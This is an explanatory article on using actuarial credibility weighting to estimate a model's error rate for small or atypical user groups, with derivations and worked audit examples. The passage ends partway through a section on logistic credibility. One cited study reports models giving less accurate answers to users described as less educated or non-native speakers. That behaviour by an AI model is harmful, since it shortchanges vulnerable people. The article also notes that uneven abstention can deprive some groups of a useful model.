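# Actuarial credibility weighting as a guide to how far a model's output can be trusted for atypical cases

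## Why models are less reliable for unusual cases, and what a warning should do

Actuaries use credibility weighting to estimate insurance claims for a group whose record is too short to trust on its own. They combine the group's claims with an outside estimate, usually the population average, and give the group's claims more weight when there is more data. The shorter the record, the closer the result stays to the outside estimate.

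The same question arises with AI models. A hospital may know that its model errs on 8% of all cases but have only a handful of checked answers for patients like the current one. The actuaries' credibility weight might help decide when to warn that an output is unreliable for an atypical case, meaning an input or person unlike most of the data developers used to train or test the model.

Two methods from machine learning already do related work. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels or an interval containing the answers that can't yet be ruled out for a case, instead of a single answer. It uses cases with known answers, held out of training, to make that set or interval contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Selective prediction has the model respond only when a score, such as its confidence, is high enough, so users trade the share of cases it answers against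 the error rate among those answers. Researchers have worked on credibility weighting, these two methods, and several combinations of the three, but no published study appears to have compared credibility weighting as a per-user warning with both of the other methods.

### What a good average leaves out

An overall error rate weights each group by its share of the test cases. Suppose a model errs on 40% of the cases from a group that makes up 1% of the test, and on 5% of all other cases. The overall error rate is 5.35%, compared with 5% if the group fared as well as everyone else. Few people reading a test report would notice the difference.

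Rare groups often fare worse, partly because the model had little to learn from. A language model learns through many small adjustments that improve its prediction of the next piece of text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text. Common facts push the model steadily in one direction, while a rare fact gives it a few noisy pushes that later updates from common material often overwrite. Even a rare fact that survives training may not reach the user, because the usual ways of generating text exclude unlikely continuations, which may include the right one.

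The newest models still show the gap. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in five languages on 100 questions about demographic and health statistics, asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66–79% on the British and American questions. No model scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language barely improved their scores, so most of the failures came from missing knowledge rather than translation. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because 81 of the Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report, and a model that had memorised it would have scored far higher.

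Such gaps also depend on the subject of the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Afolabi and colleagues extended their test to all 54 African countries using their best-performing model, which scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. The two results come from different models and questions, so an error rate for "African users" would mean little without specifying the kind of question, and it might not hold for the next model.

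More data about other people does not help a model predict a case that departs from their pattern. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) gives the example of an 89-year-old who is an active gymnast. A model that has learned that 89-year-olds need walking aids will be wrong about the gymnast, however many other 89-year-olds its training data includes.

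Error rates are also hard to measure for groups with few cases. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives the standard result that the variance of a group's average score is the variance of a single score divided by the number of cases. For an error rate $p$ and $n$ audited answers, the standard error is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a true rate of 8%, 1,500 audited answers give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while 15 give one of 7 points, nearly as large as the rate itself. An audit is thus least able to detect a high error rate in the groups most likely to have one.

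### Three kinds of unusual case

"Unusual" can mean that the input is strange, that the data include few people from the person's group, or that the system has no earlier data on the person. These often occur together, but a method that detects one can miss the others.

An atypical input is a single case unlike most of the training data. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

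$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y).$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure atypicality by estimating how probable an input like $x$ is among cases with each possible label $y$, then taking the highest value. If even that is low, the input is unlike anything in the training data. For language models, they use the improbability of the prompt itself. Atypicality differs from low confidence. A drawing that could be a hog or a comic book is ambiguous, so the model should have low confidence even if it was trained on plenty of similar pictures. A photograph of a toy hog may resemble nothing in the training data and still get a confident answer. Among predictions with the same confidence, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) also uses both signals to estimate which inputs a neural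 network will misclassify.

An underrepresented group has few examples in the training or audit data, however many people belong to it. The languages in the Nigerian test have tens to hundreds of millions of speakers but a tiny share of the web's text. A member of such a group can send an input that looks ordinary. In the extreme case, which Elstner and Potthast describe, the model's inputs omit the trait that decides someone's case. A loan model with no field for the decisive fact cannot flag its absence, and neither can any score computed from the existing fields. Elstner and Potthast propose asking people which facts matter in their own case and then measuring how many of these the inputs cover, but they have so far demonstrated this only on synthetic data.

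A new user may be as ordinary as anyone else, but the system has no record of their past outcomes. Credibility weighting therefore gives the personal record no weight and uses only the outside estimate, which may be excellent or badly wrong.

Whether a detector flags a dialect as unusual can depend on what the detector measures. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared standard American English with African American English. For sentences that a rule-based program had converted from one to the other, a text-embedding model, which represents meaning as numbers, gave the two versions a similarity above 0.98. But perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about three times as high for the African American English version. A detector that uses perplexity would therefore have flagged these sentences, while one that compares meanings would have missed them. There would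 have been some reason to flag them, because every model family that Yang tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when the same kind of problem was written in African American English.

### Evidence that reliability depends on the user

Engineers who study software reliability have long held that a program's failure rate depends on how it is used. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this to chatbots. Two people with the same model can meet failures at different rates because they ask different things or need different things from the answer. In one example Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. At those rates, someone whose questions resemble the first test nine times in ten would meet errors about 13% of the time, and someone with the opposite mix about 41% of the time. Zhao's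 article is a research agenda, and nobody has validated its framework as a whole, but this calculation doesn't depend on the framework.

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested a tool that interviews patients and recommends an antidepressant. They had a language model play the patients in 500 conversations, with medical histories built from real health records and varying levels of health literacy. The tool had to match each thing a patient mentioned to the right medical concept. Its first choice was correct 65.9% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 47.6% for patients with limited health literacy to 81.9% for proficient ones. "My morning pill for my nerves", for example, is harder to match than "20 mg of fluoxetine". The matching errors also affected the drug recommendations, where the F1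 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 for limited literacy and 0.73 for proficient. These patients were simulated, and real people with limited health literacy may express themselves less uniformly than a model that imitates them.

Elsewhere the differences are smaller. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing requests in more and less fluent English. Response quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, measured on a four-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size raised quality by about 0.21 points. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before each question. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately when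 the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. However, real users seldom describe themselves this way, and all three models are now old.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) placed real conversation histories before high-stakes questions and found statistically significant but limited differences between sociodemographic groups. The topic of the earlier conversation mattered more. At least for these questions, what people ask about and how they phrase it seem to account for more of the variation than their demographic group does, so a warning based only on demographic labels may flag the wrong cases.

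All of these studies assume that someone can mark an answer as good or bad without knowing who will read it. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that this assumption fails for psychiatric patients. Advice to call the police or go into hiding suits most people who might write that a cartel is after them, but it can reinforce the delusion of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Training on psychiatric conversations might teach a model to handle patients with common symptoms, but not those the paper calls "atypically atypical", who have rare combinations of symptoms and circumstances. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The paper also allows that every encounter is atypical in some sense, which, taken literally, would mean that a warning applied to every case. Even so, an audit that uses one marking scheme for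 everybody can record a harmful answer as correct.

A model's own confidence is not enough to show how far its output can be trusted. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares a standard classifier's average confidence with its accuracy in one set of survey data, across twelve groups defined by ethnicity and education. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the group, so a single confidence threshold would screen out errors less strictly in some groups than in others.

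### What a useful warning must do

In a hypothetical example, a model's true error rate averages 8% across many groups, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. In one small group, 3 of 15 audited answers are wrong. The tolerance, meaning the highest error rate people will accept without a warning, is 15%.

The group had 3 errors in 15 answers, an error rate of 20%, which is above the tolerance. The population average is well below the tolerance. Chance could explain the difference, because a group with a true rate of 8% would have at least that many errors about one time in nine. But a true rate of 25% would also fit the record.

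A warning must first of all catch unreliable outputs, which in the example are outputs for groups whose true error rate exceeds 15%. It does not have to identify which individual answers are wrong. Even at a 20% error rate, four answers in five are right, so a reader who takes the warning to mean that a particular answer is wrong will usually be mistaken.

A warning must also avoid flagging reliable outputs, which is hard because unreliable groups are uncommon. If the true rates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about one group in twenty lies above the tolerance, or 50 groups in 1,000. A warning that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 flags 45 groups correctly and 95 incorrectly, so about two in three warnings are false. People learn to ignore such a warning, or they stop using a model that serves them well. Selective prediction can also deprive people of a useful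 model when it abstains more often for some groups and languages than for others.

A warning must also work with little data, which rules out the two most obvious rules. A cautious developer might warn every group until its own record shows, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 15%. In Zhao's example of this kind of test, a service with an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9% does not pass because the limit is 2.5%. With only 15 audited answers per group, the developer would have to warn every group, because even a group with no errors has an upper bound of about 18%. A developer more worried about false alarms might warn a group only when its record shows, with the same confidence, that its error rate is above 15%. The group would then get no warning until 6 of the 15 answers were wrong. If 3 are wrong, the group's record can't establish with that confidence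 whether the error rate is above or below 15%, so any better decision has to draw on what is known about the other groups.

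## How the credibility weight is derived and estimated

An insurer that has covered a small firm for three years could set the next premium from the firm's own claims alone. A single bad accident would then multiply the premium, and a firm with no claims would pay nothing. The insurer could also charge every firm the same, but careful firms would then pay for careless ones and might leave for a competitor. *Credibility*, a chapter in an actuarial textbook, likens an insurer that follows each client's record exactly to a lender, because it smooths each client's losses over time without anybody sharing the risk. American actuaries settled on a compromise:

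$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own record} + (1 - Z) \times \text{complement}.$$

The credibility weight $Z$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a group's own record. The remaining weight, $1 - Z$, goes to an outside estimate called the complement. When auditors check a model, the group's own record is the error rate they observe in that group, and the complement can be the average error rate across all groups.

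Actuaries have two main ways of choosing $Z$. Limited fluctuation credibility sets the amount of data a record needs to be used alone, and gives smaller records less weight. Greatest-accuracy credibility uses the $Z$ that gives the mixture the smallest expected squared error. Both use "credibility" in a narrow sense. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, repeats another actuary's warning that outsiders may take "low credibility" to mean "not believable", when it only means that the data get less than full weight in an average. People could easily make the same mistake with a model, where a low $Z$ for a group means that auditors have little evidence from it, not that the model answers it badly.

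### How large a record must be to stand alone

Mowbray (1914), in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure is Necessary*, asked how much payroll an insurer must have covered before the claims give a dependable rate for workers' compensation. To answer this, actuaries now choose a margin and a probability. Most commonly, they require the observed number of claims to fall within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time.

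Suppose the expected number of claims is $m$, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that can each happen at any time. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m}$. For large counts the distribution is close to a normal curve, which has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The record is just large enough when those 1.645 standard deviations equal 5% of the mean:

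$$1.645\sqrt{m} = 0.05\,m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}082.$$

An insurer with 1,082 claims gives its own claims record full credibility, $Z = 1$. US pension rules likewise give full weight to a pension plan's own mortality record at 1,082 deaths.

The standard needs a small correction for audit errors. Each answer can be wrong only once, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and Atkinson shows that the standard falls to $(1-p) \times 1{,}082$ events, where $p$ is the error rate. At an error rate of 8%, the standard is about 996 errors, or 12,450 audited answers, which few groups in any audit would approach.

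For smaller records the weight is

$$Z = \sqrt{n/n_0},$$

where $n$ is the size of the record and $n_0$ the size that earns full credibility. An insurer with 270 claims, a quarter of the standard, gives them a weight of about one half. Dean, in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, explains where the square root comes from. If single outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and multiplying that average by $Z$ multiplies its variance by $Z^2$. Setting $Z^2 = n/n_0$ makes the result $\sigma^2/n_0$, which is the variance of a record that just meets the full standard. A small record can therefore move the premium about by chance no more than a large one would.

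The method does not require 5% and 90%. Canadian life actuaries have used 3% and 90%, which requires 3,007 deaths. The US agency that runs Medicare proposed 10% and 95%, which would give 384 claims in the Poisson formula. The count can also mislead when some events matter more than others. In one of Atkinson's examples, a study of 273 deaths gets a weight of 0.51 if every death counts equally, but only 0.38 if each counts in proportion to the size of the policy, because a few large policies then dominate the result. An audit that scored errors by how much harm they did would have the same problem.

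The method also treats the complement as free of error. Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, drop that assumption. In one of their versions, $Z$ times the error in the own record must stay within a margin with high probability, and so must $1-Z$ times the error in the complement. The first condition sets a maximum for $Z$ and the second sets a minimum. When both sources are noisy enough, the minimum exceeds the maximum and no weight is acceptable. The classical method can't produce that result because it can always fall back on the complement, but the result may be correct for a new kind of user in a newly deployed system.

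In the running example, a small group has 3 errors in 15 audited answers and the population averages 8%. If we calculate the full-credibility standard from the population's error rate, the square-root rule gives those 15 answers a weight of $\sqrt{15/12{,}450} = 0.035$, and the estimate moves only from 8% to 8.4%. The weight is so small because the standard uses a tolerance of 5% of 8%, or 0.4 percentage points, which is a tenth of the standard deviation of the groups' true error rates (4 points). The formula has no term for how much groups differ.

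### The mixture with the smallest expected error

Four years after Mowbray's paper, Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, described an investigation by a committee of actuaries into how to adjust an employer's premium to its own record. Whitney's formula for the weight was

$$Z = \frac{n}{n + k},$$

which rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without reaching 1. For decades actuaries set the constant $k$ by judgment or precedent. Atkinson mentions two options. Setting $k$ at 270 claims matches the square-root rule at the halfway point, and setting it at 120 gives a weight of 0.9 at 1,082 claims.

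In *Experience Rating in Subsets of Risks*, Bichsel described a problem very similar in form to that of a model audit. An insurer divides its clients by profession or region and has reason to believe that the subsets differ, but they are too small to rate from their own claims. The insurer must decide how to combine each subset's claims with those of the whole. In 1967 Hans Bühlmann gave the general answer, which also replaced the judgment about $k$ with a quantity that actuaries can estimate.

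For a group with $n$ audited answers, $X_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The group has an unobserved true error rate $\Theta$. Across groups, the true rates have mean $\mu$ and variance $a$, the between-group variance. Individual outcomes vary by chance around their group's true rate, and the average of that variance over all groups is $v$, the within-group variance. We assume that a group's answers are independent given its true rate, and that this rate stays constant throughout the audit.

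Bühlmann considered only estimates that are linear in the data, of the form $c_0 + c_1X_1 + \dots + c_nX_n$, and looked for the coefficients that minimise

$$E\Big[\big(\Theta - c_0 - \textstyle\sum_j c_jX_j\big)^2\Big].$$

The expectation runs over both the random choice of a group and the random outcomes within it. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. For $c_0$ this gives

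$$c_0 = \mu\,\big(1 - \textstyle\sum_j c_j\big),$$

so any weight that does not go to the group's answers goes to the population mean. For each of the other coefficients $c_i$, after substituting this value of $c_0$, it gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, \Theta) = \textstyle\sum_j c_j \operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j).$$

The covariances are simple. Two different answers from the same group have only the group's true rate in common, so their covariance is $a$. The covariance between an answer and the true rate is also $a$. The covariance of an answer with itself is its total variance, $a + v$. The equation becomes

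$$a = a\textstyle\sum_j c_j + v\,c_i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_i = \dfrac{a}{v}\big(1 - \textstyle\sum_j c_j\big).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $i$, so every answer gets the same coefficient $c$. Replacing the sum by $nc$ and solving gives $c = a/(v + na)$. The $n$ answers together have the weight

$$Z = nc = \frac{na}{v + na} = \frac{n}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{v}{a},$$

and the best linear estimate is $Z\bar X + (1-Z)\mu$, where $\bar X$ is the group's observed error rate. Bühlmann's result has the same form as Whitney's formula, but now $k$, the credibility coefficient, has a definite meaning. It is the number of observations at which the group's own record and the population mean get equal weight.

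A shorter calculation shows why the balance falls where it does. If we give the own record any weight $z$, the expected squared error is

$$z^2\,\frac{v}{n} + (1-z)^2\,a.$$

The first term is the error from chance in a short record, and the second is the error from treating the group as more average than it is. Putting more weight on the record increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest at $z = a/(a + v/n)$, which is $Z$ again, and the remaining error is $(1-Z)\,a$.

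$Z$ falls with chance variation within groups, which makes a short record less reliable, and rises with real differences between groups, which make the population mean a poorer guide to any one group. If all groups had the same true error rate, $a$ and $Z$ would both be zero however long the record, and there would be no reason to estimate each group separately.

### The weight in the running example

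When outcomes can only be right or wrong, $v$ follows from $\mu$ and $a$. An answer picked at random from a random group is wrong with probability $\mu$, so its total variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which must equal $v + a$. In the example, $\mu = 0.08$, so the total variance is 0.0736. The true error rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so $a = 0.04^2 = 0.0016$. Therefore $v = 0.0736 - 0.0016 = 0.072$, and $k = v/a = 0.072/0.0016 = 45$.

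The group with 15 audited answers therefore has a weight of $15/60 = 0.25$, and its estimated error rate is

$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 8\% = 11\%.$$

The table shows how the estimate changes if auditors check more answers, or none, and the observed rate stays at 20%. The last two columns apply the square-root rule to the same records.

| Audited answers | Errors | Greatest-accuracy $Z$ | Estimate | Square-root $Z$ | Estimate |
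|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none observed | 0 | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| 15 | 3 | 0.25 | 11% | 0.035 | 8.4% |
| 45 | 9 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.06 | 8.7% |
| 405 | 81 | 0.9 | 18.8% | 0.18 | 10.2% |

The two methods disagree most in the last row. A group with a true error rate of 10.2%, the square-root rule's estimate, would almost never have 81 errors in 405 answers. The rule is meant to stop premiums from jumping, which an insurer may have good reasons to want. Greatest-accuracy credibility is better for deciding whether to warn users, where the aim is the most accurate estimate. From here on, $Z$ means Bühlmann's weight.

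With 15 answers per group, the blend is only modestly more accurate than using the population's 8% for every group. Its typical error, measured as the square root of the expected squared error, is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4 for the population rate and 6.9 for each group's raw rate. With 405 answers, the raw rate and the blend are almost equally accurate, with typical errors of about 1.3 points each.

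The value of $Z$ depends on how many answers the auditors checked, not on how many errors they found. A group with no errors in 15 answers and a group with ten both have a weight of 0.25, but their estimated error rates are 6% and 23%. Judging whether the model serves a group badly therefore requires the estimate.

### Records of unequal size

The derivation gives every observation equal weight, but insurers often have data that arrive in unequal lots. One of Dean's exercises concerns a company that ran 9 vehicles in one year, 12 in the next and 15 in the year after that. Its average number of claims per vehicle is a steadier figure in the third year than in the first. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model by giving each average a weight $w$, the amount of exposure behind it, and assuming that its chance variance is inversely proportional to $w$. The same minimisation then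 leads to

$$Z_i = \frac{w_i}{w_i + k},$$

where $w_i$ is group $i$'s total exposure and its own record is now a weighted average. The company had 13 claims over 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36 claims per vehicle. The exercise's population has a mean of 0.5 and a $k$ of 10, so $Z$ is 36/46, or 0.78, and the estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle. For a fleet of 18 vehicles in the fourth year, the insurer would expect about 7 claims.

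In an audit the exposure is the number of answers, so the formula changes nothing if auditors keep every individual result. It matters when they have only summaries, such as monthly error rates, because a month with 5 audited answers should not count as much as one with 500. *Credibility* works through an example of five insurance policies over twelve years, with and without the weights. Leaving out the weights hardly changes four of the premiums, but it changes the premium for the policy with the least exposure by giving that policy's record too much credit. In an audit, leaving out the weights would most distort the estimates for underrepresented groups.

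The formula is still in use. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same weight and builds a version of it into a neural network that prices car insurance.

### When the weighted average is the exact Bayesian answer

Bühlmann's estimate is the best linear estimate, but a nonlinear one could be better. The full Bayesian approach specifies a distribution of true rates across groups, updates it with the group's record using Bayes' theorem, and takes the mean of the updated distribution. If the specified distribution is right, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error. However, this approach requires someone to specify the whole distribution, while Bühlmann's method needs only $\mu$, $v$ and $a$.

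For error rates the two can coincide. Suppose the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After $x$ errors in $n$ answers, the Bayesian estimate is

$$\frac{\alpha + x}{\alpha + \beta + n},$$

and Dean notes that Bühlmann's formula gives exactly the same number, with $k = \alpha + \beta$. The beta distribution with $\alpha = 3.6$ and $\beta = 41.4$ has the mean and variance of the running example. Three errors in 15 answers then give $6.6/60$, or 11%, as before. The population mean acts like 45 earlier answers with 3.6 errors among them, to which auditors add the 15 they have checked.

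Actuaries call this exact credibility. It also holds when claims follow a Poisson distribution and the true claim rates follow a gamma distribution. *An Experience Rating Formula* (Keffer, 1929) applied this combination to group insurance decades before Bühlmann. In 1974 William Jewell proved that exact credibility holds for a broad class of distributions, including the binomial, the Poisson and the normal, provided that updating the distribution of true rates with new data changes its parameters but not its form.

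Outside these cases the linear formula can go badly wrong for extreme records. *Credibility* has an example in which half of all drivers are good, with an average of 0.05 claims a year, and half are bad, with 0.15. The population mean is 0.1, $v$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.0025, so $k$ is 40 and a single year of data has a weight of 1/41. After a year with one claim, the linear and Bayesian estimates are nearly the same, at 0.122 and 0.123. After a year with three claims, the linear estimate is 0.171, which is higher than even the bad drivers' rate. The Bayesian estimate is 0.146, because a driver with three claims is almost certainly a bad one. Error rates could fall into two clusters in the same way if a model handles most languages well and a few hardly at all, with little in between. The weighted average would then be least accurate for some of the groups that most need a warning.

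### Estimating the mean and the two variances

In practice, auditors have to estimate $\mu$, $v$ and $a$ from the groups. With $r$ groups of $n$ audited answers each, they estimate $\mu$ by averaging the observed group rates. They estimate $v$ by computing the sample variance of the outcomes within each group and averaging these variances over the groups. When outcomes are simply right or wrong, a group's sample variance is its error rate times its success rate, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$.

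The between-group variance takes one more step. Even if every group had the same true rate, the observed rates would differ by chance, with a variance of $v/n$. The estimate subtracts this amount from the variance actually observed:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\big(\bar X_i - \hat\mu\big)^2 - \frac{\hat v}{n}.$$

In the running example, with 15 answers per group, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.0064. Chance accounts for 0.0048 of that, which leaves about 0.0016 for real differences between groups. Skipping the subtraction would overestimate the variance of the real differences fourfold and give a $Z$ of 0.57 instead of 0.25.

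The subtraction requires at least two answers from each group. Insurers can sometimes use a single year of data, because a client can make several claims in that year. In another example from *Credibility*, 340 holders of theft insurance averaged 0.618 claims, with a variance of 0.706. If all the clients were alike and their claims followed a Poisson distribution, the variance would also have been 0.618, so the excess of 0.088 estimates $a$. One audited answer per user isn't enough to estimate how much users differ, because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is $\mu(1-\mu)$ regardless of those differences. An auditor who wants to give each user a personal weight has to check several answers from at least some of them.

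When groups differ in size, the estimate becomes

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_i w_i(\bar X_i - \bar X)^2 - (r-1)\,\hat v}{w - \sum_i w_i^2/w},$$

where $w$ is the total exposure and $\bar X$ the average over all of it. *Credibility* applies this to two group contracts with exposures of 160 and 335 and average costs of 212.5 and 188.1 per unit. The estimates are 25,161 for $v$ and 182.5 for $a$, so $k$ is about 138. The weights are 0.54 and 0.71, and the estimated costs move towards each other, to 204.8 and 190.4.

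Unequal sizes also make it less obvious how to estimate the mean. An average over all answers is mostly an average over the largest group. Dean gives an alternative that weights each group's rate by its $Z$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i Z_i\bar X_i}{\sum_i Z_i}.$$

Insurers use the mean weighted by $Z$ because the estimates for all groups then add up to the total losses observed. For small groups, the choice of mean can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose $k$ is 45 and an audit has one group with 10,000 answers and a 5% error rate, and nine groups with 15 answers each and a 15% error rate. The average over all answers is 5.1%. The average weighted by $Z$ is 11.9%, because the large group's weight is close to 1 and the nine small groups have weights of 0.25 each. The estimate for a small group is 7.6% using the average over all answers and 12.7% using the average weighted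 by $Z$.

### The link with empirical Bayes and James–Stein

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It uses a formula of the Bayesian kind, but the collection of groups itself supplies the quantities that a Bayesian would otherwise have to assume. Its best-known relative outside insurance is an estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. When all groups have records of equal size, putting the estimates of $v$ and $a$ into Bühlmann's formula gives

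$$\hat Z = 1 - \frac{(r-1)\,\hat v/n}{\sum_i(\bar X_i - \hat\mu)^2}.$$

The version of the James–Stein estimator that pulls results towards their common mean has the same form, but with $r-3$ in place of $r-1$ and a known $v$.

Bühlmann's argument treats the groups as random draws from a population, whereas the James–Stein theorem makes no assumption about where the true values come from. If the observed averages are normally distributed with equal and known variance, and there are at least four groups, then shrinkage gives a lower total expected squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Error rates from 15 answers are only roughly normal, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. The theorem also covers only the total error over all groups, so a group far from the others can end up with a worse estimate than its own raw rate.

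### Negative estimates and too few groups

The estimate of $a$ comes from a subtraction, so it can be negative, even though a variance cannot. *Credibility* shows how easily this happens, using two companies with three years of claims each. When the companies average 8 and 12, with an average within-company variance of 5, the estimate of $a$ is $8 - 5/3 = 6.3$, and $Z$ is 0.79. If the second company's claims instead average 8 and vary much more from year to year, the average within-company variance is 22.5, and the estimate of $a$ is $0 - 22.5/3 = -7.5$.

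The usual fix is to set a negative estimate to zero, which makes $Z$ zero for every group. *Credibility* and Dean are stricter and conclude that the method cannot be used on such data. The choice affects warnings because, with $Z$ at zero, every group gets the population's error rate as its estimate, and if that rate is acceptable, nobody gets a warning. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model serves all groups equally well, when the audit was too small to separate real differences from chance.

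In the running example, with ten groups of 15 answers and the observed rates treated as roughly normal, the estimate of $a$ has a standard error of about 0.0030, nearly twice the true value of 0.0016, and is negative about one time in three. If the estimate is one standard error too high, $k$ falls from 45 to 16 and the weight of a 15-answer record rises from 0.25 to 0.49. With 100 groups, the estimate is negative about 3% of the time, but if it is one standard error too high or too low, $k$ is still 29 or 104, and the estimate for the group with three errors is 12.1% or 9.5%, respectively.

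Checking more answers from the same ten groups improves the estimate of $k$ only up to a point. Even with 1,500 answers per group, the one-standard-error range for $k$ still runs from about 30 to 88, because ten groups are too few to show how widely true rates vary. An auditor with a fixed budget may get a better estimate by adding groups instead of checking more answers in each.

A wrong $k$ reduces accuracy less than these ranges suggest. Using a weight $z$ instead of the best weight $Z$ adds $(z-Z)^2(a + v/n)$ to the expected squared error, which is small when the two weights are close. With 100 groups, being one standard error off adds 5–8%. With ten groups, the overestimate adds about 31% and a weight of zero adds 33%, and either cancels nearly all the benefit of blending. Auditors with so few groups would do better to take $k$ from earlier audits of similar models, or to choose it by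 judgment as Whitney's contemporaries did, and to check whether their conclusions hold when $k$ is halved or doubled.

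## Blending a model's prediction with a person's own record

Insurers usually start from a "manual premium" rather than a plain population average. A pricing model derives this premium from what the insurer knows about a client, and the insurer then adjusts it to the client's own claims, as Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2024) explain in *Effective Experience Rating for Large Insurance Portfolios via Surrogate Modeling*. The same correction works for any model that predicts a number for a person with a record of past outcomes. The model's prediction becomes the complement, and the person's record adjusts it up or down.

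Suppose a model predicts how far a patient's blood sugar will rise after a meal. The rise depends on the meal, so the record should show how far the model's earlier predictions missed. If $m(x)$ is the prediction for meal $x$, and $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ are the rises after $n$ earlier meals, the corrected prediction is

$$m(x) + Z \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - m(x_j)\big), \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n+k}.$$

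The coefficient $k$ is still $v/a$, but $a$ now measures the model's lasting errors, which are its average errors for each patient over many meals. If those errors have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL across patients, $a$ is 225. If single meals vary around the patient's own average with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, $v$ is 900 and $k$ is 4. For a patient whose blood sugar rose by an average of 30 mg/dL more than predicted over four recorded meals, $Z$ is one half, so the correction adds 15 mg/dL to the next prediction.

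Suppose a better model has lasting errors with a standard deviation of 10. Then $a$ is 100, $k$ is 9, and the same four meals have a weight of 0.31. $Z$ is lower because there is less lasting error for the record to correct.

The formula assumes that the model is right on average across patients. It also assumes that developers did not train the model on the meals used to measure its past errors, since that training would make the errors look too small. After an update, developers can run the new model on the old meals and recompute the errors if they kept the inputs.

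The correction needs numerical outputs, such as amounts or probabilities, because it averages two values, and two drafts of a letter can't be averaged. It also reduces the record to one average, so a patient whose blood sugar rose by 30 more than predicted all four times gets the same correction as one with three accurate predictions and one rise that was 120 more than predicted. For models where a weighted average is a poor approximation, Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues propose running the full Bayesian calculation for a small share of clients, say 5%, fitting a simpler formula to the results, and using that formula for everyone else.

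### Weights that depend on the client, and records that age

The standard formula uses one $k$ for every client and gives old data as much weight as new. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, tested both assumptions on the commercial motor business of 96 US insurers, treating each company as one client. The record is the company's loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), and its premium income measures how much data the ratio is based on. Morris fitted the methods to 2001–2005, using earlier years as history, and predicted 2006 and 2007.

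The single $k$ failed for small companies. Estimated separately, $k$ was about \$0.6 million of premiums for the smallest third of companies, \$9 million for the middle third and \$51 million for the largest. The pooled estimate of \$17.5 million gave a typical small company's record a weight of 0.16, while the estimate for small companies alone would have given it 0.85. The predictions for small companies were therefore much too close together. When two predictions differed by one percentage point, the actual loss ratios differed by about four points on average.

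Morris replaces the usual weight with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With $E$ for the total premiums behind the record,

$$Z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + b\log E)}}.$$

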